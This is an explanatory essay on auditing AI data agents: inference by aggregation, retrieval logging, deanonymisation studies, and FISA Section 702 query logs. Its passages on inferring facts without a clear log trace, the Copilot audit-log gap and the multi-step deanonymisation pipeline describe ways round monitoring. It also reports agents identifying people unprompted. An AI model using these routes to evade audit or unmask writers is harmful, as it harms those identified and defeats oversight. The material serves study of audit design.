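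Refusing more often causes some harmless requests to fail. With shared histories and voting, between 66 and 70 percent of the harmless requests succeeded. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive scenario with a harmless one and counted how often a defence handled both correctly. The best combination of model and method did so for 61.8 percent of pairs.

A theoretical result explains why agents can't protect the whole system by each following its own limit. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents in which each one passes its output to the next. Agent *i* has a secret *S*ᵢ and an output *O*ᵢ, and its limit is

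I(*O*ᵢ ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ,

where I measures how much the output reveals about the secret. Even if every agent stays within its limit, the chain as a whole can leak much more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

Disclosure doesn't always build up steadily, however. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations for up to 20 turns and counted each protected value the first time an agent disclosed it. In one group of channels, 188 of the 311 disclosures happened in the second and third turns, and only 69 in the last ten. The study found no evidence of sustained accumulation. This is evidence against the idea that leaks come mainly from long conversations, but the study counted only values that agents stated. Bell's pay would not have counted until the agent stated it, even though the two totals had already revealed it.

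### Tracking disclosure over a whole session

Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on the whole session, and they recommend controls that track everything the agent has released so far. These controls are online auditing applied to an agent instead of a user.

*PlanTwin* (2026) contains a simple working version. It gives each object, such as a person's record, a limit on how much the system may disclose about it. Each field has a cost that reflects how much it helps to identify the object, and a field counts only the first time. If B(*o*) is the total cost so far for object *o*, Δ(*o*) the cost of the new fields and τ(*o*) the limit, the system releases the new fields only if

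B(*o*) + Δ(*o*) ≤ τ(*o*).

Suppose Norhaven assigns 1 point to a person's name, 2 to their role, and 4 each to their travel and calendar, with a limit of 10 per person. An agent that has read Lindqvist's name, role and travel has used 7 points, so the tracker blocks the calendar. But the agent can read the same three fields for Osei and Tan, who have their own limits, and notice that all three people keep flying to Turin. The tracker misses this clue to the merger because it counts points separately for each person. It would also miss the subtraction that revealed Bell's pay, because a payroll total isn't a field in anyone's record. *PlanTwin* presents its rule as a practical limit, not a full guarantee.

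For totals, a better tracker could use the exact test for sums. For other data, it would need the agent's read set, including files and notes from memory that never passed through the database. It would also need a list of protected facts and an account of how a reader could infer them. Controlled query evaluation is limited by the lack of this same knowledge. A language model could judge disclosures without such a list, but the results for *SAFENLIDB* and for Patil and colleagues' defenders suggest that it would miss some disclosures and block many harmless requests.

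The tracker also has to process queries in order. If an agent requests both payroll totals simultaneously and the tracker checks each against a history that doesn't include the other, it will approve both. Millstone and colleagues note that rules based on past events need a trustworthy, ordered record of those events. Such a record is harder to keep when an agent sends hundreds of queries at once.

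Even a perfect tracker for one session is easy to get around. The budget planner could ask for the March total today and the April total tomorrow in a new conversation. To prevent this, the organisation has to keep a permanent history for each person. That history would be a sensitive record of everyone's work, and Millstone and colleagues recommend keeping audit records minimal and short-lived. As the history accumulates, an analyst who has used the payroll data for three years may also exceed any reasonable limit and be unable to do the job.

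Two colleagues can also request one total each and compare the results, unless the tracker keeps a single history for all users, as a statistical auditor would have to. An agent whose memory is shared between users can combine totals without their cooperation, because a total it saved while helping one person is still available when it answers the next.

Other agents are even harder to cover. An employee can use both the finance department's agent and the personnel department's agent, which may come from different vendors and keep separate histories. Millstone and colleagues' proxy can check a request from an agent further down a chain only if the platform identifies that agent, and it has no access to the messages that agents send each other. A tracker without access to those messages would count the two payroll queries but miss a message in which one agent gives the other the answer.

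## Models that read whole document collections

An organisation also keeps sensitive information in emails, meeting notes and contracts. These have no columns to restrict or add up, so an auditor can't apply the test for sums or trace the links between tables. An agent can still read thousands of them, and the usual logs show which files it opened but very little about what it could work out from them.

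### How a model searches documents

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages that seem most relevant to a request and the model reads them before answering. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article about US foreign intelligence surveillance, explains the search step by comparing two kinds of index. A traditional search engine keeps a list of words and, for each word, the documents that contain it. A semantic index stores embeddings instead, so a search can find passages that share no words with the request.

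Suppose Norhaven gives its agent 50,000 ordinary office documents, none of which mentions the merger. Software splits each document into passages of a few hundred words, computes an embedding for each passage and stores the embeddings in an index. When someone makes a request, the software computes an embedding for that too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a request **r** and a passage **p**, it is

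sim(**r**, **p**) = (**r** · **p**) / (|**r**| |**p**|),

where **r** · **p** means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |**r**| is the length of **r**. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
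|---|---|---|
| Request: "preparations for a merger" | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| "Tan to check the competition rules before 2 April" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "The canteen will close early on Friday" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The note about Tan comes first, although a search for the word "merger" would have missed it. The software puts the closest passages, perhaps ten or twenty, into the model's context, and the model uses them to write an answer.

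Products differ in what they record, but a typical log looks something like this:

| Step | What a typical log holds |
|---|---|
| Split the documents and build the index | The indexing program's account and the files it opened |
| Compute an embedding for the request | The text of the request, or a reference to it |
| Find the closest passages | Sometimes the passages and their similarity scores |
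| Load them into the context | Often only the names of the files they came from |
| Read and reason | Nothing |
| Answer | The text of the answer, or a reference to it |

According to Microsoft, each audit record for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, includes the user, the time, the model's name and version, and every file, email or other item that the assistant used. It also includes each item's sensitivity label and whether a policy blocked access. This is more detail than pgAudit logs about an SQL query, but it identifies only files, not the passages within them. For custom agents, Microsoft warns that the log contains only an identifier for the conversation, and a separate security tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text".

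To know what the model read, an auditor needs a record of which passages the system retrieved, from which documents, with what similarity scores and under which access filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this retrieval provenance. Retrieval software doesn't have to keep any of it. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard retrieval method has no built-in way to record which version of a document informed an answer, although an organisation can add one.

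The citations in an answer can't replace this record. Amazon, OpenAI and Google all sell retrieval tools that link answers to their sources, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the model generates the citations itself and nobody verifies them independently. Even correct citations may be incomplete. *ProvenAI* (2026) explains that passages the model read but didn't cite can still affect what it writes. If Norhaven's agent reads the note about Tan alongside a travel report and cites only the travel report, someone who checks the citations won't know that the agent also read the note.

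### Asking the same question of every row

Semantic operators let a model examine everything in a table or collection, whereas retrieval gives it a small selection of passages. The user writes a condition in ordinary language, and the system applies it to each row. *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced the idea in a system called LOTUS and reports that large database vendors have adopted it.

*Sema* (2026), a later system, has five such operators. A filter keeps the rows that pass a test, and a projection computes a new value for each row. A join matches rows from two tables, an order-by ranks rows, and an aggregate combines many rows into one result, such as a summary. Suppose Norhaven has managers' notes on 2,000 employees and someone filters them by the condition "this employee is probably looking for another job". The simplest method calls the model 2,000 times, once for each note. A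 join needs far more calls because the simplest version tests every pair of rows, so matching the notes with 500 expense claims would take a million calls.

This is easier to audit than SQL in one respect, because the log contains the user's question in plain words. But the filter produces information that the database never held. Norhaven has no column for who wants to leave, so nobody restricted access to that information, and an investigator couldn't have named it in an audit expression. The filter's output is a list of likely leavers, which anyone can save as a new table.

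*From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer model calls. The system calls the model once to write a short program that imitates the test, and the program then checks every row without the model. Its results may differ from the model's own judgements. The program examines all 2,000 notes, but hardly any of them enter the model's context, so an auditor who looked only at the context would greatly underestimate how much data the agent had used.

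A model with a large enough context can also skip the search and load whole files. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. The log may correctly show that an agent read a 300-page project file, but the fact that matters could be in a single sentence that the log doesn't identify.

### Four ways to learn something without leaving a clear trace

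*The search text does not have to name the person.* Suppose Norhaven runs an anonymous staff survey and a manager asks the agent to summarise complaints about night shifts. In one comment, the writer mentions moving from Leeds in January. The agent has also read the staff list, which shows that only one person on nights did so, and it can therefore identify the writer. As with Moreau's diagnosis, searching the log for the person's name would find nothing.

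In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make such connections without being asked to identify anyone. They gave each agent two tables of ten people each. One table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the type of clue, o4-mini in 25 to 50 percent and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers also chose questions that needed both tables, which made a connection more likely than in everyday work. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced the rates to 7 percent or less, but the agents also did somewhat worse on the business questions.

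One bulk read can support any number of later questions. Suppose an agent loads a year of project emails to write a timeline, and the user then asks it who opposed the project, which supplier is about to lose its contract and whose marriage is in trouble. The agent answers from text already in its context, so the log records only the original read, which had a legitimate purpose. In SQL, a question about a different subject usually needs a new query, which gives a reviewer another chance to notice it.

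*A model can complete an inference with knowledge from its training data.* Suppose an agent reads one anonymous complaint about safety at a Norhaven factory. The writer is an engineer who has published a popular blog for ten years, and the model recognises the engineer's opinions and turns of phrase. The read log lists only the complaint, because the blog posts that made it identifiable were in the training data and the agent never had to fetch them.

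*An agent can answer questions from a derived store without access to the original.* The saved note about the trips to Turin was one example. Suppose the agent also saves a summary of Norhaven's meeting notes every Friday, and the personnel department later restricts the notes of a meeting about a grievance. The agent can still answer questions about the grievance from its summary. The search index carries a similar risk. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that turn embeddings back into text, and others that use similarity scores to find out whether a particular document is in the collection. Restricting or deleting a document therefore protects it only if someone also updates every index and summary built from it.

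### How well models can identify a writer

Much of the evidence that models infer unstated facts from text comes from attempts to identify people, where researchers can check the answer. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their writing with high accuracy. These details only narrow down who someone might be, and researchers have since tested whether models can also name the person.

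Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent with web search could identify people from summaries of their posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They used 338 people who had linked their forum profile to their LinkedIn page, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent recall), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

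They also built a system without web search, to test how the method works on a large scale. It had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and extracts details such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A search compares embeddings of these details and finds the 100 most similar accounts.
3. One model picks the best candidate, and a stronger model checks the match.
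4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the system makes a guess only if the score is high enough.

With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts. The embedding search alone found 4.4 percent, and a statistical method adapted from an attack on anonymous film ratings found 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from a model reading the candidates and reasoning about them.

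People who publish a link to their real name are probably less careful than those who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for this reason. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for other people, but precision also depends on how often the person is among the candidates at all. If π is the proportion of searches that have a true match, then

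precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*).

Here *T* is the share of people with a match whom the system identifies correctly, and *F* is the share of that group it matches to the wrong account. *G* is the share of people without a match for whom it guesses anyway. Suppose *T* is 50 percent, *F* is 2 percent and *G* is 1 percent. If everyone has a match, the precision is 96 percent. If only one person in a hundred has a match, it falls to 33 percent, because most guesses are then about people who aren't among the candidates. An attacker can compensate by guessing only when the system's confidence is very high. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that the method would still find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match.

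An employer that wanted to find out who wrote an anonymous survey comment would have a much easier task, since the writer is almost certainly one of a few hundred people on the staff list. The employer could also compare the comment with thousands of signed emails.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates, web access or other tools. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews.

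The same model identified the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent of those by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. Its confidence helped indicate which answers were correct. On the study's public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 25 percent. Desai and colleagues estimate that their experiments on human writers cost about $2,700, excluding some runs.

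The models used more than the topic to identify people. For 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author 12 percent of the time from only five keywords, 53 percent from the title and abstract, and 76 percent from the full text. It named 28 percent of peer reviewers from their reviews, but only 2 percent from the title and abstract of the paper under review.

What the model knew about the writer beforehand mattered most. Desai and colleagues asked the models how familiar they were with each Reddit username, then compared the answers with how often they identified that person's comments. They also varied how much reasoning the models did. For Claude Fable 5.2, the results were:

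| Familiarity with the account | Identified with low reasoning effort | Identified with maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

Each row compares attempts on the same kind of comment with the same access to data, so a log of reads would be identical for both columns. Yet extra reasoning made the model nearly five times as likely to find the answer for accounts it knew only a little about.

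The table also shows that the model could rarely name anyone it hadn't learned about in training, which protects most employees, who have published little, from being recognized through training knowledge alone. An agent with access to their signed emails could still identify them by comparing those emails with an anonymous comment, because the emails provide the writing samples that the model's training data lacked.

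Rewriting a text to disguise its author only partly works. Opus 5.5 named 41 percent of the reviewers from a set of private peer reviews, and 16 percent after another model paraphrased the reviews. For 34 short stories by authors it knew very well, it named the right author for 32 before paraphrasing and 27 or 28 after.

### When a complete record of reads is enough

Despite these results, there is a good argument for relying on read logs. An agent can learn what a document collection contains only by reading it or something derived from it. If Moreau's diagnosis exists only in the hospital's records, an agent that has received no data that depends on it can't know the diagnosis, however well it reasons. This principle corresponds to a formal bound in information theory.

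What an agent reads is also easier to record than what a person reads. A person can glance at a colleague's screen or remember a conversation from last year, and no log will show it. Other software assembles the text in an agent's context and can save every passage in the order the model received it.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and asked agents to find out who each person was. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings and saved the searches and results. This record let them see when a person's name first reached the agent.

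Once the name appeared in a search result, the agents identified the right person in 91 percent of cases. But even the most successful setup found the name for only 53 percent of the interviews. These agents had much more trouble finding the evidence than drawing the conclusion from it, which suggests that limiting what an agent may read can prevent many inferences.

Their experiment also shows where such limits stop working. Three models identified between 15 and 28 percent of the people without any search. Wen and Li looked more closely at one of them, Kimi K3, by taking cases it had solved with search and running them again with search turned off:

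| What happened with search on | Still correct with search off |
|---|---|
| The model saw the name in a result before searching for it | 25% |
| The model searched for the name before seeing it in any result | 81% |

In the top row, the agent mostly depended on what it read, so an organisation could have stopped it by blocking the search results. In the bottom row, the model usually had the answer already and searched only to check it. An auditor could still have found a strong clue in the log, because the agent searched for a name that appeared in nothing it had read. Without a search tool, the model would have reached most of the same conclusions and left no such clue.

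Logs of what an agent reads also show information missing from its answers, as in Millstone and colleagues' tests. When Wen and Li repeated their test on 143 interviews and told the agents not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell from 75 to 22 percent. Yet in 37 percent of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction but had retrieved the correct name for 62 percent of the interviews.

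Administrators can also spot an account that reads in bulk, such as one that opens 10,000 files in ten minutes, and slow it down or block it. Lermen and colleagues suggest such measures for online forums, including limits on request rates and bulk exports. These measures work best where bulk reads are unusual. If fifty agents at Norhaven each load a thousand documents every morning to write routine reports, one more such read will not attract attention. An organisation that limits each agent to the documents its task requires will have fewer bulk reads, and the remaining ones will be a stronger sign of misuse.

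The main practical difficulty is keeping a complete log. In 2025, Heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, described a way to make Copilot read a document without a proper record. If the user asked for a summary without a link to the document, the audit log received an empty entry. Logging seems to have depended on how the assistant presented its answer, but it should have happened when the assistant received the file. Microsoft has since fixed the fault, but according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, it did not notify customers. They therefore had no reason to suspect their logs were incomplete.

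A record of reads can limit what an agent may have learned only if it covers every route to the data, including programs the agent runs, search indexes, saved summaries and messages from other agents. It also has to identify which passages the agent read and which versions of them, because a file name reveals little about a file that changes every day. Even then, the limit is useful only for facts the model can't supply from its training.

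Moreau's diagnosis and Bell's pay are facts of this kind. If the hospital's log is complete and lists four agents that received data dependent on the diagnosis, an investigator can examine those agents' tasks and rule out the rest. The Norhaven merger is harder because the clues are in routine travel and calendar entries. With a complete log, an investigator could rule out every agent that never received those entries, but the remaining agents might include every one that books a flight or arranges a meeting.

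## Logged queries in United States foreign intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the fullest public test of whether logged queries can control what people learn from a document collection. It lets intelligence agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad, which inevitably brings in messages from Americans in touch with them. To search the collection for an American, an FBI investigator must label the search as one for an American, write down a reason and get approval. Government lawyers outside the FBI have been checking every search with that label, and a court reviews the rules each year. Few companies watch their query logs so closely. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continues under a court approval that runs until March 2027.

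### What the law counts as a query

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, allows the government to demand communications from US phone, email and cloud companies without a court order for each person it watches. The targets must be non-US persons who are probably outside the country. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, and certain American companies and associations. If an American emails a target, the agencies lawfully collect that email too. Patel notes in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 and has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds.

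The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves procedures rather than individual targets. These procedures cover choosing targets, searching the data, and minimisation, which means deleting or hiding irrelevant information about Americans. The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center all hold raw, unminimised data, and the querying rules apply to it.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the legal definition of a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the contents of raw communications, or details about them such as who wrote to whom. An action therefore counts as a query only if it uses terms and retrieves data, and the government and the court have had to decide what "terms" and "retrieve" mean.

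Under the FBI's procedures, the user must be looking for foreign intelligence and have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some. The user must also choose terms that won't bring back much unrelated material. A search is a US-person query if a term is likely to identify a US person, as a name, phone number or email address would. Since 2018, the law has required the government to keep a record of every such term.

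### How the FBI's records fell short

The lawyers who review the FBI's queries work for the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI. For several years they found few problems, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches. Many were in batch jobs, which run a long list of terms for a single stated reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries.

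In October 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as applied, were inconsistent with both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Part of the problem was that the FBI, unlike the other three agencies, didn't make analysts write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, so a reviewer could see a name in the log without knowing why anyone had searched for it. Independent lawyers advising the court suggested requiring users to write a reason before seeing any results. The FBI adopted this rule, and the court approved the revised procedures in September 2019.

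At first, users could pick a reason from a drop-down menu. In 2021, the court doubted that choosing a menu item counted as a written statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a text box where users had to write their own explanation.

The log also depended on users to label their own searches. In 2021, reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled queries, and over 90 percent of these were searches for Americans that users hadn't marked as searches for Americans. Some users didn't know they were searching intercepted messages, because the FBI's software included Section 702 data in every search unless they opted out.

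Despite these faults, review of the queries exposed serious misuse. The Justice Department reported batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the 2020 protests, as well as searches for members of Congress. Log review detects this kind of misuse well because the search terms name the people being searched for.

The FBI and Congress added controls over the following years:

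| Date | New control at the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A written reason before the user sees the results of a US-person query |
| June 2021 | A lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries |
| June to August 2021 | No Section 702 data in a search unless the user asks for it |
| March 2022 | The deputy director's approval for searches about US officials, candidates and other sensitive subjects |
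| April 2024 | Approval before every US-person query, an audit of each one within 180 days, and a ban, with exceptions, on searches made only to find evidence of a crime |

The last row comes from the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also wrote several of the earlier controls into law.

### What the falling counts show

The number of US-person queries fell dramatically as the FBI introduced these controls:

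| Twelve months to November | US-person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

Most of the rise in 2021 came from batch jobs for a single investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into US infrastructure. The reported figure for 2025 was 7,413.

A larger share of the remaining queries also followed the rules. According to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023), a notice from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, the court calculated that about 1.8 percent of the FBI's queries broke the querying standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined the year beginning in April 2024 and found that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. It relied on the National Security Division's decisions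 about individual queries rather than making its own, and it warned that one good year didn't prove the problem was over.

People disagree about whether the fall in queries is good. The court wrote in 2024 that the decline alone indicated less intrusion on Americans' privacy. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they feared that investigators were missing threats because they had stopped running necessary searches. Witnesses blamed the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". Nobody has analysed the causes, and none of the interviewees who run queries said they were personally reluctant.

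The small numbers also make such close supervision possible. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI queried Section 702 data in the year the inspector general studied, so a typical user ran only two to four US-person queries. Lawyers can read the reasons for all of these queries. The FBI's own audit office, which has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, was already struggling, and witnesses doubted it could keep checking every query if the number rose.

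A data agent could send 5,518 queries in minutes. Requiring a separate factual justification and approval for each one would make the agent useless. If a lawyer instead approved them all for one general reason, the FBI would be repeating the batch jobs that caused the original trouble.

### A search that the log missed

The count for 2024 also leaves out an unknown number of searches. The FBI's main system for Section 702 data has a filter for the messages collected from a target's account. A user could open a list of the "participants" who had communicated with the target, pick one, and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a query, because the user was only narrowing material already on the screen.

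Suppose an investigator is lawfully reading the messages of a foreign arms dealer, and one of the dealer's contacts is an American called Alvarez. Before 2025, the investigator could find Alvarez's messages in two ways:

| | Typing "Alvarez" as a search term | Picking Alvarez from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Messages found | Alvarez's messages with any target in the FBI's data | Alvarez's messages with the dealer |
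| Written reason | Required | None |
| Approval | Required | None |
| Included in the official count | Yes | No |
| Record for the auditors | Yes | None |

The National Security Division discovered the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI employees use it during office visits and training, and periodically notice functions that break the rules. They concluded that using the filter counted as a query and reported it to the court. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, rebuilt it so that each use would trigger the normal prompts and records, and restored it later that year.

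The division argued that most uses of the filter would probably have met the querying standard. If the original search was proper, the filter could only show part of what the investigator was already allowed to read. This is a reasonable defence on access, but the rules for US-person queries exist to control when the government singles out an American, and investigators used the filter to do that. The division also couldn't test its argument, because the system had kept no record of past uses.

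The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, calls this a systemic violation of the 2024 law. Supporters of the programme can point out that the reviewers found the fault and told the court, and that the FBI fixed it. Both descriptions are fair. The reviewers found the filter by looking at the software. They could not have found it by reviewing the log, because it left nothing there, and that is worrying for anyone designing an audit.

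The inspector general's favourable findings therefore apply only to searches that the system recognised as queries. Part of the rise to 7,413 in 2025 may come from better counting, as the rebuilt filter began to record its searches.

### A ruling that the government has not released

In March 2026, the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but again objected to filtering tools. Techdirt's *Administration Apparently Planning To Blow Off FISA Court's Ordered Fixes*, which draws on a New York Times report, says that several agencies, not only the FBI, used such tools and that the court ordered the government to "re-engineer the filter". Analysts could use the filter to pick out the messages of particular people who had been in contact with a foreigner. *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026) cites WIRED as saying that analysts could extract Americans'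 messages without the approvals, reasons or records that the law requires.

The opinion is still secret, so it isn't clear how many searches the ruling covers or how closely these tools resemble the one the FBI had already rebuilt. Demand Progress, a campaign group, says the government kept no audit trail of the searches and that the public will probably never find out what happened.

The government is supposed to review important opinions for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September in this case. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline had passed without publication. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct in *Why is the Government Hiding Court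 Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on 24 November.

### Machine processing that is not a query

The FBI did not log its use of the filter because it had misread the definition of a query. In 2023, the NSA changed its own definition openly and with the court's permission. Its new procedures exclude "processing" from the definition. Processing includes turning raw data into a readable form and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information".

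The exclusion has two exceptions. An action isn't processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if, without anyone inspecting the data, it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The ordinary reason for the exclusion, according to ODNI, is that software often has to label and index data before an analyst can search it. If every such step counted as a query, the NSA would need a foreign intelligence reason to index each message before it knew what the message said.

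*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the law review note cited earlier on search indexes, explains why the court agreed. The court took retrieval to be the core of a query and treated everything from typing the terms to getting the results as a single action. In its view, privacy is at stake when a human or an algorithm inspects or uses the retrieved information, but not when software has only sorted the data. Its example was software that puts an American on a no-fly list with no human involved.

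The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts still have to submit a proper query to see anything in them, and the smaller datasets are less likely to contain information about Americans. The court thought such processing might sometimes improve privacy.

In April 2024, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. An analyst has to choose to use the tool when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's procedures contain no exclusion for processing, but the court considered the tool similar enough to the NSA's systems to approve it for the same reasons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the tool as processing data more efficiently "in a manner that does not involve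 a query".

The government has blacked out the technical details. The Note infers that these tools probably resemble semantic search built on a language model. This is plausible because both do much of their processing before anyone searches, but older software can also mine and label text.

If the Note is right, the definition would divide up the work of such a system roughly as follows:

| What the software does | Exempt as processing? |
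|---|---|
| Computes an embedding for every message | Yes |
| Labels some writers as likely couriers and stores the labels | Apparently, until someone sees the labels or something uses them |
| Shows an analyst the messages of everyone with that label | No |
| Reports a writer to border officials automatically | No |

The second row is the difficult one because deciding that someone is probably a courier is an inference about a person, and it may be the most sensitive step in the process. It still counts as labelling as long as the result stays in the database. The Note acknowledges that the statute contains no exclusion for processing, and that such an exclusion could allow some intelligence analysis outside the law's limits.

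### Whether it matters if only a machine looks

The Note nevertheless defends the court's approach with a test it calls human observability. Under this test, an automated system deserves closer legal scrutiny only if it makes private information observable outside the system.

The idea extends an argument by Orin Kerr, a law professor. Kerr argues that privacy is invaded when private information becomes open to human observation, but he leaves AI out of the argument because its workings are so hard to explain. The Note argues that nobody has to explain them, because a court can examine the system's outputs alone. A person can observe a result by reading it, and a traveller turned away at an airport can observe the effect of a no-fly list, even if no official ever looked at the data.

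The Note also concludes that a human analyst has to start every query. Section 702 procedures require a factual reason before the search, and according to the Note, current AI systems probably could not supply one without first looking at the protected data. On this reading, a data agent could organise the collection but not decide whom to look up.

This test gives auditors a boundary they can monitor without understanding how a model reasons. A log of every indexing step would contain billions of entries of little use to anyone. The test also fits the common intuition that a spam filter that scans a private letter does less harm than a neighbour who reads it.

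But the test reveals little about how much analysis produced the results. Suppose an analyst asks which of the arms dealer's contacts to investigate first. The system has already processed 40,000 messages, and it returns three names. The log shows one proper query about a foreign target and three results, just as it would if the software had only counted emails. An auditor couldn't tell whether the ranking depended on the contacts' politics, their debts or their medical problems.

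The Note gives a partial answer. Because the court treats everything from the search terms to the results as one action, a judge reviewing the query could ask how the system chose the names. But a useful reply would require a record of what the software had used, and the querying rules require a record of only the term and the reason.

The court's reasoning may also be stricter than the Note's. The court said an algorithm inspecting retrieved information raises the same privacy concern as a person doing so. A data agent inspects retrieved information when it fetches messages, reads them and decides what to search for next, even if no human sees them. Under the Note's test, those messages would remain unobservable until the agent reported something. No published ruling has settled this question. Patel says that if the court has considered how the agencies use AI under Section 702, its analysis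 is still classified.

### Finding an American without naming one

Patel argues that language models weaken the safeguards even when everyone follows them. The rules for US-person queries apply when an analyst enters a term that identifies an American. A model matches by meaning, so an analyst could ask who is organising a protest and receive the name of someone whose messages never use the word "protest". Because the analyst typed no identifier, a record of US-person terms would not include the query. A model can also write and refine its own search terms.

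The search would still need a foreign intelligence purpose, which a question about an ordinary protest should lack. Questions about foreign agents or sanctions would have one, but their answers can identify Americans just as easily. Patel's objection is therefore strongest for searches that are otherwise proper. The 2024 law requires approval and an audit for a search that names an American, but not for one that finds an American by description.

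Patel sees a similar problem with masking. When an agency sends out an intelligence report, it replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records the request and its decision. A model could work out the name from details in several reports without making a request or leaving an obvious trace. The experiments with anonymous posts and reviews make this plausible, and an intelligence agency is more likely than most organisations to hold the other writing that a model needs to identify someone obscure.

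Patel also discusses the rule that agencies should delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years. They may keep it longer if a senior official certifies in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. Few people had time to write such justifications for old messages, but a model could draft thousands. The official would still have to sign them, but might not read them carefully. A model could also draft the written reasons for queries. The court doubted that the FBI's drop-down menu produced a real statement of facts, and a model's fluent paragraph could look like one even if nobody had checked its facts.

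These are arguments about what models could do. Patel offers no evidence that an agency has used one to get around the rules, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find. The best reply is that the safeguards work together. The surveillance court has held that searches for Americans are reasonable because the targeting rules keep most irrelevant people out of the data, minimisation removes or hides much of the rest, and the querying rules require a proper purpose. The FBI, for instance, received data on only about 3.67 percent of the government's targets in 2024. The Note adds that messages with a foreign target reveal a much narrower part of an American's life than a phone or laptop would.

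This reply is strongest when the model uses only the intercepted messages, because the targeting rules then limit what it can infer. But a model that can also draw on its training, commercial data or an agency's other files may need only a few emails with a foreign contact to infer what the messages leave out.

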